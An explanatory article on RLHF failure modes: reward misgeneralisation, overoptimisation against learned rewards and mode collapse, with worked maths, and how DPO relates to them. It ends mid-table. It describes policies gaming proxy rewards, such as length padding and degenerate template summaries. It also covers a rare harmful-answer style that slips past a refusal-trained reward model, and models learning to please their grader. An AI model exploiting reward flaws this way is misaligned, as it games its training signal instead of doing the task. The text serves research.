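# Reward misgeneralisation and mode collapse in RLHF, and whether DPO-type objectives reduce them

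## How preference training works, and the two failures at issue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that this network scores highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one stage of post-training, the training that follows after a model has learned to predict text from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside training on example responses and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come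 from checking answers in mathematics or code rather than from people's preferences.

Two failures recur in accounts of RLHF. The scoring network can give high scores to poor responses that differ from the ones people compared, and the trained model's responses can lose variety. In 2023 a group at Stanford University proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no scoring network or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler to run, but whether it also avoids the two failures depends on what causes each one.

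### From comparisons to a trained policy

In an early and well-documented example of preference training, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a man of 20 asks for tips about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. In the shorter of two candidate summaries, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring and do. In the fuller one, he is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his first ever date, is nervous and excited, and would like tips.

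In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$ (here, the post), the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, filtered to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments). Imitation is a limited training signal because it raises the probability of every human-written summary, including the bad ones, and penalises a made-up fact no more than a synonym that differs from the human's wording.

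The next step is to collect preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. Hired labellers read a post and picked the better of two summaries, which came from the current policy, the SFT model, the original poster or various baselines. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. The labels are noisy, since labellers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

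A separate network, the explicit reward model, then learns to give any prompt and response a single score $r(x, y)$. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding a layer with one output to the SFT model. Scores and choices are linked by the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

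$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the fuller beach summary has a score of 1 and the shorter one a score of 0, the formula predicts that people will choose the fuller one 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises the figure to 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap enters the formula.

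The reward model's loss is the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the labels people actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. In the beach example the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the fuller summary and 1.31 if the labeller chose the shorter. Training shifts the scores so that the average loss over all the pairs falls.

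In the last stage the policy generates its own summaries, the reward model scores each finished one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

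Stiennon and colleagues optimised it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeatedly samples a batch of responses from the current policy, then takes several rounds of gradient steps on that batch. These steps raise the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lower the probability of those that led to less. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, for example to the range 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the policy further using the same batch.

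People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a supervised model ten times its size.

### The KL penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response, take the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, then average these logs over the responses that the policy produces:

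$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose only the two beach summaries are possible and the reference policy produces each half the time. A policy that produces the fuller one 90% of the time has a divergence of $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$. A policy that always produces it has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

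The coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly the objective penalises that divergence. If the fuller summary gets a reward of 1 and the shorter gets 0, the objective is as follows.

| Probability of the fuller summary | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at $\beta = 1$ | Objective at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
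| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy that never varies is the worst of the three. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is the best.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. One term therefore has to guard against both failures. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that a larger $\beta$ limits the damage from wrong rewards on unfamiliar inputs but also holds the policy near its starting point, which lowers performance even where the rewards are right.

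### Reward misgeneralisation, overoptimisation and mode collapse

*Reward misgeneralisation* occurs when a learned reward fits its training comparisons but ranks other responses wrongly. This can happen even if, as Chaudhari and colleagues assume, the feedback reveals people's true reward exactly and the reward model fits it without error, because many different functions fit the same data perfectly and almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. The data cover only a tiny fraction of possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size they cite for Meta's LLaMA models, there are about $10^{216}$ possible sequences of 48 tokens, and Stiennon and colleagues had fewer than 65,000 comparisons. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that no SFT model would produce, but reinforcement learning changes what the model produces and can shift its output towards text that is *out-of-distribution*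 for the reward model, meaning unlike its training data.

*Overoptimisation* occurs when further training keeps improving a faulty proxy objective while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by training policies at a range of $\beta$ values. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Misgeneralisation is a property of the reward, whereas overoptimisation happens during training, so a reward model with serious errors does little harm if the policy never produces the responses on which it errs.

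*Mode collapse* means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few kinds of response even though others are as good. Some narrowing is an improvement, because it removes worse responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. In other cases, such as the gender balance of the people in generated text, people want the output to vary. Per-input diversity (variety among responses to the same prompt) and across-input diversity (variety among responses to different prompts) need to be measured separately.

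The two failures can occur together, as in the summaries Stiennon and colleagues published from one overoptimised policy. The posts include one about taking up gymnastics, one about a broken fridge and one about looking for work. In the summaries of all three, somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by a run of question marks and, in most cases, a misspelt plea for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, but they show both overoptimisation, in their low quality, and a loss of across-input diversity, in their shared template.

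Yet either failure can occur without the other. If the reward is exactly right and the two beach summaries are equally good, expected reward is the same whether the policy alternates between them or always produces one, so the reward term does nothing to preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty only opposing that pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that only record whether a response is valid, where no learned preference score can be wrong. The ideal policy in that setting would keep the starting model's variety and drop only the invalid responses, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, when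 $\beta$ is small enough, any increase in the share of valid responses outweighs closeness to the starting model, so training drifts towards narrow policies that are nearly always valid. This is a qualitative prediction from the mathematics and does not measure how much variety a given model loses.

Conversely, a policy can produce varied outputs but be trained on a bad reward. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved existing summaries. Where an edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy optimised against a reward model with this bias towards length could generate a hundred differently worded summaries of the beach post that were all too long, and a measure of diversity would not detect the problem.

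### Where a survey of RLHF's problems put them

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of reward model and policy. They classed each problem as tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies reward misgeneralisation as a fundamental problem with the reward model, because no finite sample can perfectly represent a distribution with infinitely many possible outcomes, and the inputs a model receives in use always differ from those in training. The paper acknowledges that this classification is borderline, since better sampling helps. It classifies mode collapse as a problem with the policy that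 can occur even when the learned reward accurately reflects human evaluations. It calls mode collapse tractable because some forms of reinforcement learning aim to match a whole distribution of responses instead of seeking the highest scores.

The reason Casper and colleagues give for calling misgeneralisation "fundamental" also applies outside RLHF, because any method that learns from a finite set of preference pairs, including DPO, faces the same gap in its data. They listed DPO among remedies for problems with the policy, not among those for the reward model. They also described how mode collapse can entrench misgeneralisation. Developers can correct a reward model by collecting new comparisons of the policy's current outputs, but once the policy has stopped generating varied alternatives, those comparisons no longer expose the reward model's errors.

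### What DPO removes

DPO keeps the preference pairs, the reference policy and $\beta$, but removes the explicit reward model and the loop in which the policy generates responses, receives scores and updates. It instead trains the policy with a single classification loss on the preference pairs. In this loss, each response's score is its *implicit reward*, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability of that response. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a simpler way to optimise the same objective as RLHF, expected reward minus the KL penalty.

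To judge whether DPO reduces these failures, we therefore need to know whether it changes the training objective or only how the policy is optimised for it. If the objective is the same, any narrowness in the optimal policy will persist, as will the errors that come from having few comparisons. The optimisation method could still matter, because two methods with the same objective can produce different policies when data are limited and training is imperfect. PPO trains on responses that the policy has just generated, whereas DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set that people labelled beforehand.

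## How a learned reward fails once a model is optimised against it

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held out from training. These pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they cover the kind of text the policy wrote before reinforcement learning but not the out-of-distribution text it may write later.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far a reward model's accuracy drops on responses unlike its training data. They paired responses that policies produced during reinforcement learning with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, then checked whether the reward model ranked each pair correctly, using a larger reward model's rankings as the correct ones. They also trained a network to predict which tokens could come next in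 the reward model's training data. For responses made up entirely of such tokens, the reward model ranked 75.91% of pairs correctly, about the same as on its held-out test. For responses with at least one other token, it ranked 58.10% correctly, when guessing would give 50%. These unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on.

### From a good fit to a bad policy

A reward model can fit its comparisons by relying on a superficial cue such as length. If the more informative answer won in most training pairs and was also the longer one, a function that scores informativeness and a function that counts words both fit the labels. Held-out pairs cannot separate the two functions, because length and informativeness go together there as well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a sign of this in real reward models, where optimising a policy against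 one does not always raise its score under another trained on the same data.

Reinforcement learning then exposes the difference between the two functions. The policy generates a batch of responses, some of them longer than usual. If the reward model has learned to reward length, those responses get higher scores, PPO makes them more probable, and the next batch is longer still. After enough rounds, the policy is padding its answers. Length no longer correlates with informativeness, so it no longer predicts which answer people would choose.

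Random errors can also lead training to favour overrated responses. Even if a reward model overrates as many responses as it underrates, the highest-scoring response in a batch is more likely than an average one to be overrated, and training makes the highest-scoring responses more common.

### Length as a cheap cue

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) tested how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from response length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labelled by humans. Stack contains answers to technical questions, labelled using upvotes. RLCD contains dialogue responses that a language model wrote when prompted for either a better or a worse reply.

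| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per response, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
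| Win rate against the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Longer responses were preferred only somewhat more often than shorter ones in the training pairs, yet the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the reward within bands hardly rose, so nearly all the gain came from longer responses. That estimate is weakened by how rarely WebGPT responses from before and after PPO fell in the same band. In a second run, with a stronger KL penalty and shorter responses, length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

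They then dropped the learned reward and rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. The resulting policies beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may themselves favour long answers. But that preference cannot be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length-only policy won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens, whereas choosing the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% with an average of 141.

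The KL penalty seems to have helped. Without it, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding incurs a large penalty because it is improbable under the reference policy, so the model can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by writing more descriptively.

The length bias came from the training of the reward model. The model gave the two responses in most training pairs almost the same score. Most of the pairs it ranked confidently were ones where the longer response had won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response had won. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely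 better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing worked well only on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time.

Part of the correlation between reward and length may be legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The edited summaries that Stiennon and colleagues tested are clearer evidence of error in the reward model, because people preferred the shorter versions more often than the model did.

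Reward scores also correlate with length outside the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation across 4,000 responses for a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 for recent reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. A correction meant to remove length bias raised the highest of these correlations to 0.44.

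### The overoptimisation curves

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human ratings fall under heavy optimisation, but tracing the decline in detail would have required a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed.

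They compared two ways of optimising. In *best-of-n sampling*, the unchanged policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, so that training could move the policy further from the original.

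With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, using $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ by method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and found that it still predicted the gold score well on new data up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

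The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero, which is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering $b$ to $0.3$ moves the peak to $d \approx 10.3$, a KL divergence of about 106.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold gain with $b = 0.4$ | Gold gain with $b = 0.3$ |
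|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 1.55 | 2.91 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 3.05 |

In the $b = 0.4$ column, a policy trained to a KL divergence of 148 is no better than the one it started from, although its proxy score would probably be the highest of the five. Moving to a column with a lower $b$ resembles using a larger proxy, because in reinforcement learning $b$ fell smoothly as proxies grew, while $a$ stayed nearly the same.

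More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data for four epochs did not help, whereas using four times as much new data did. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position.

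Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

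### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues explained the curves in terms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one version of the law, which involves only noise, the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error. If the gold score and the error are both normally distributed, selecting responses with high proxy scores selects for quality and for lucky errors in proportion to their variances. When the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it does not fall.

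Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation moves responses outside the range of responses the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer was always better will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

This account supports retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the constants stay the same, the formula gives a total gain of

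$$d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve without testing it, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

Gao and colleagues' setup treats the gold model's labels as true by definition, so it leaves out the error that arises when human labellers prefer a response that only appears to meet their needs. They also doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) studies a different failure, in which a model learns to please whoever or whatever is grading it. By contrast, a policy can gradually come to exploit a length bias without any representation of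 its grader.

### What later measurements changed

Several groups have since reproduced the rise and fall on openly available models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same pattern with Meta's OPT models, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Other researchers have fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO.

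The finding about policy size has less support. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that it is still based on the two sizes Gao and colleagues tested.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the initial policy cannot exceed

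$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. The limit in $K$ holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the very best responses. The other limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about the rest. Only about $2pM$ of those responses are possible answers to a given prompt, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

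If $pM$ is 1,000, the data support a KL divergence of about 7.6 nats and a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats and raises the maximum gain to about 4.5 standard deviations. Optimisation beyond the divergence that the data support can only exploit errors in the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They optimised by best-of-n sampling and by tilting the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the KL values may not apply to PPO, which uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement. Still, the slow growth with data is a reason to doubt that more comparisons of the same kind will solve the problem.

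Overoptimisation also occurs with reward models that reason before judging. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that better reasoning does not necessarily make a generative reward model, which gives its evaluation as text, harder to exploit.

### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a sufficiently accurate reward model is safe to optimise against. It measures the reward model's error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best achievable reward, on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has low error but the policy that is optimal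 for it has high regret.

If the training distribution gives every possible response some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but the error threshold that Fluri and colleagues derived shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response. There are about $10^{216}$ possible sequences of 48 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-216}$, and no practical amount of training brings the error that low.

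Lukas Fluri's post of the same title illustrates the mismatch with a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. Suppose that style makes up 0.01% of the data and has a true reward of 0, while everything else in the data has a true reward of 1. A reward model that is exactly right elsewhere but gives the rare style a reward of 1.1 has an average error of only 0.00011. The policy that maximises this learned reward always answers in the rare harmful style, so it has the worst possible regret.

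With a KL penalty, it takes a larger reward error to cause this failure, but the failure is still possible. If the reference policy also uses the style 0.01% of the time, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.92. If the reward model mistakenly gives the style 2.5, always using it scores $2.5 - 0.92 = 1.58$ after the penalty, compared with about 1 for keeping to the reference policy. The average error is still only 0.00025. Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this for RLHF with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. They showed that a reward model can fit the comparisons closely and still lead to a bad policy if, for every prompt, there is some bad response that the reference policy is unlikely enough to produce.

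Better data collection cannot always close the gap, because if a model can go wrong in enough distinct ways, any training distribution will cover at least one of them poorly. For example, if there are 1,000 harmful styles that do not overlap, their probabilities in the training data sum to at most 1, so at least one style has a probability of 0.001 or less.

These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can be compatible with the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. Neural networks often generalise better than the worst case, and a summarisation reward model that Kirk and colleagues tested still performed well on news articles. The fall from 75.91% to 58.10% that Dai and colleagues measured is a better guide to the typical size of the problem, at least in their setup. The theorems are most relevant where an adversary or a strong optimiser searches for the rare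 cases where the reward model fails. Fluri and colleagues offer them as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

The effectiveness of the KL penalty also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They show that if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and having no higher true quality.

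Suppose, for example, that the chance of a response's error exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$. Under the reference policy, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the new policy instead produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of its responses, the gain is at least as large and the divergence falls to 0.0024. Over 99% of its responses are as good or bad as before.

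The same trick is impractical with normally distributed errors, because an error 1,000 standard deviations above average is so improbable that producing one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

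They examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. The models' rewards for tens of thousands of sampled sequences looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for inputs that Starling scored unusually highly also found no way to raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the best input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

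Light tails don't explain the falling curves, because with light-tailed, independent errors the gold score should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in practice are not independent of quality. Suppose errors are large on mediocre responses and zero on very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for reward brings quality back towards the average, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

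Capping the reward would prevent the extreme case, since a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. It would do nothing about errors below the cap.

### Combining several reward models

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can reveal that a score is too high. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

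Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give a second response 1.5. The first response ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but lower by minimum score, 1 to 1.5. It also ranks lower if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because its scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its result to 0 and leaves the second response at 1.5.

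With best-of-n sampling, combining the scores improved final gold scores by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance showed no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) eliminated what remained without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did noticeably lower performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that one network with three scoring heads did about as well as three separate networks, which makes the approach practical for larger reward models.

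Ensembles cannot correct a mistake that all their members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the random seed from pretraining onwards gave better results than varying it only in fine-tuning, and that both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but some forms of reward hacking survived because every member had the same error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score converges to the policy that is optimal for the members' average reward. That is the right policy if the individual errors cancel out, but if every member overrates long answers, it will write overlong answers.

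### Keeping the policy near the reward model's data

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, which only roughly matches the region where the reward model is reliable. Dai and colleagues tried to keep the policy within that region directly, using a method they call behaviour-supported policy optimisation. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, any token that this output treats as impossible gets the lowest possible value, and the training signal for all other tokens does not change. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point as long as its text resembles the reward model's training data.

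They tested the new method in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. They compared it with PPO with and without a KL penalty, a version of PPO that caps the reward, and two ensemble methods. Under most of these alternatives, the gold score rose and then fell. With the new method, it kept rising and finished highest for all three proxy sizes, even at KL divergences where the gold scores of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. In the runs that did overoptimise, the number of unfamiliar tokens per response rose sharply as the gold score fell, which supports the idea that out-of-distribution text caused much of the decline.

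The method relies on the reward model being accurate on familiar text. It could therefore fail to remove a preference for length that the reward model learned from ordinary answers, because a policy can write longer answers without using unfamiliar tokens. Dai and colleagues also point out that some prompts may be unlike the reward model's training data, in which case the policy may have no familiar response to give.

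## Why maximising reward under a KL penalty narrows outputs

In the example with two beach summaries, the policy that always gave the same summary scored highest of the three in the table when the KL penalty was weak. The objective also has an exact solution for the best of all possible policies, and it shows that outputs can narrow even when the reward has no errors.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is an average over the policy's own responses:

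$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

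$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces the formula for $\pi^*$ back to work from 2010. The formula describes what perfect training would produce in a network that can represent any distribution.

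Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9.

| | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.950 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 52.5% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 0.952 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 0.973 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ | 88.1% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 0.988 |
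| Optimum at $\beta = 0.01$ | 99.995% | 0.003% | 0.002% | 1.000 |

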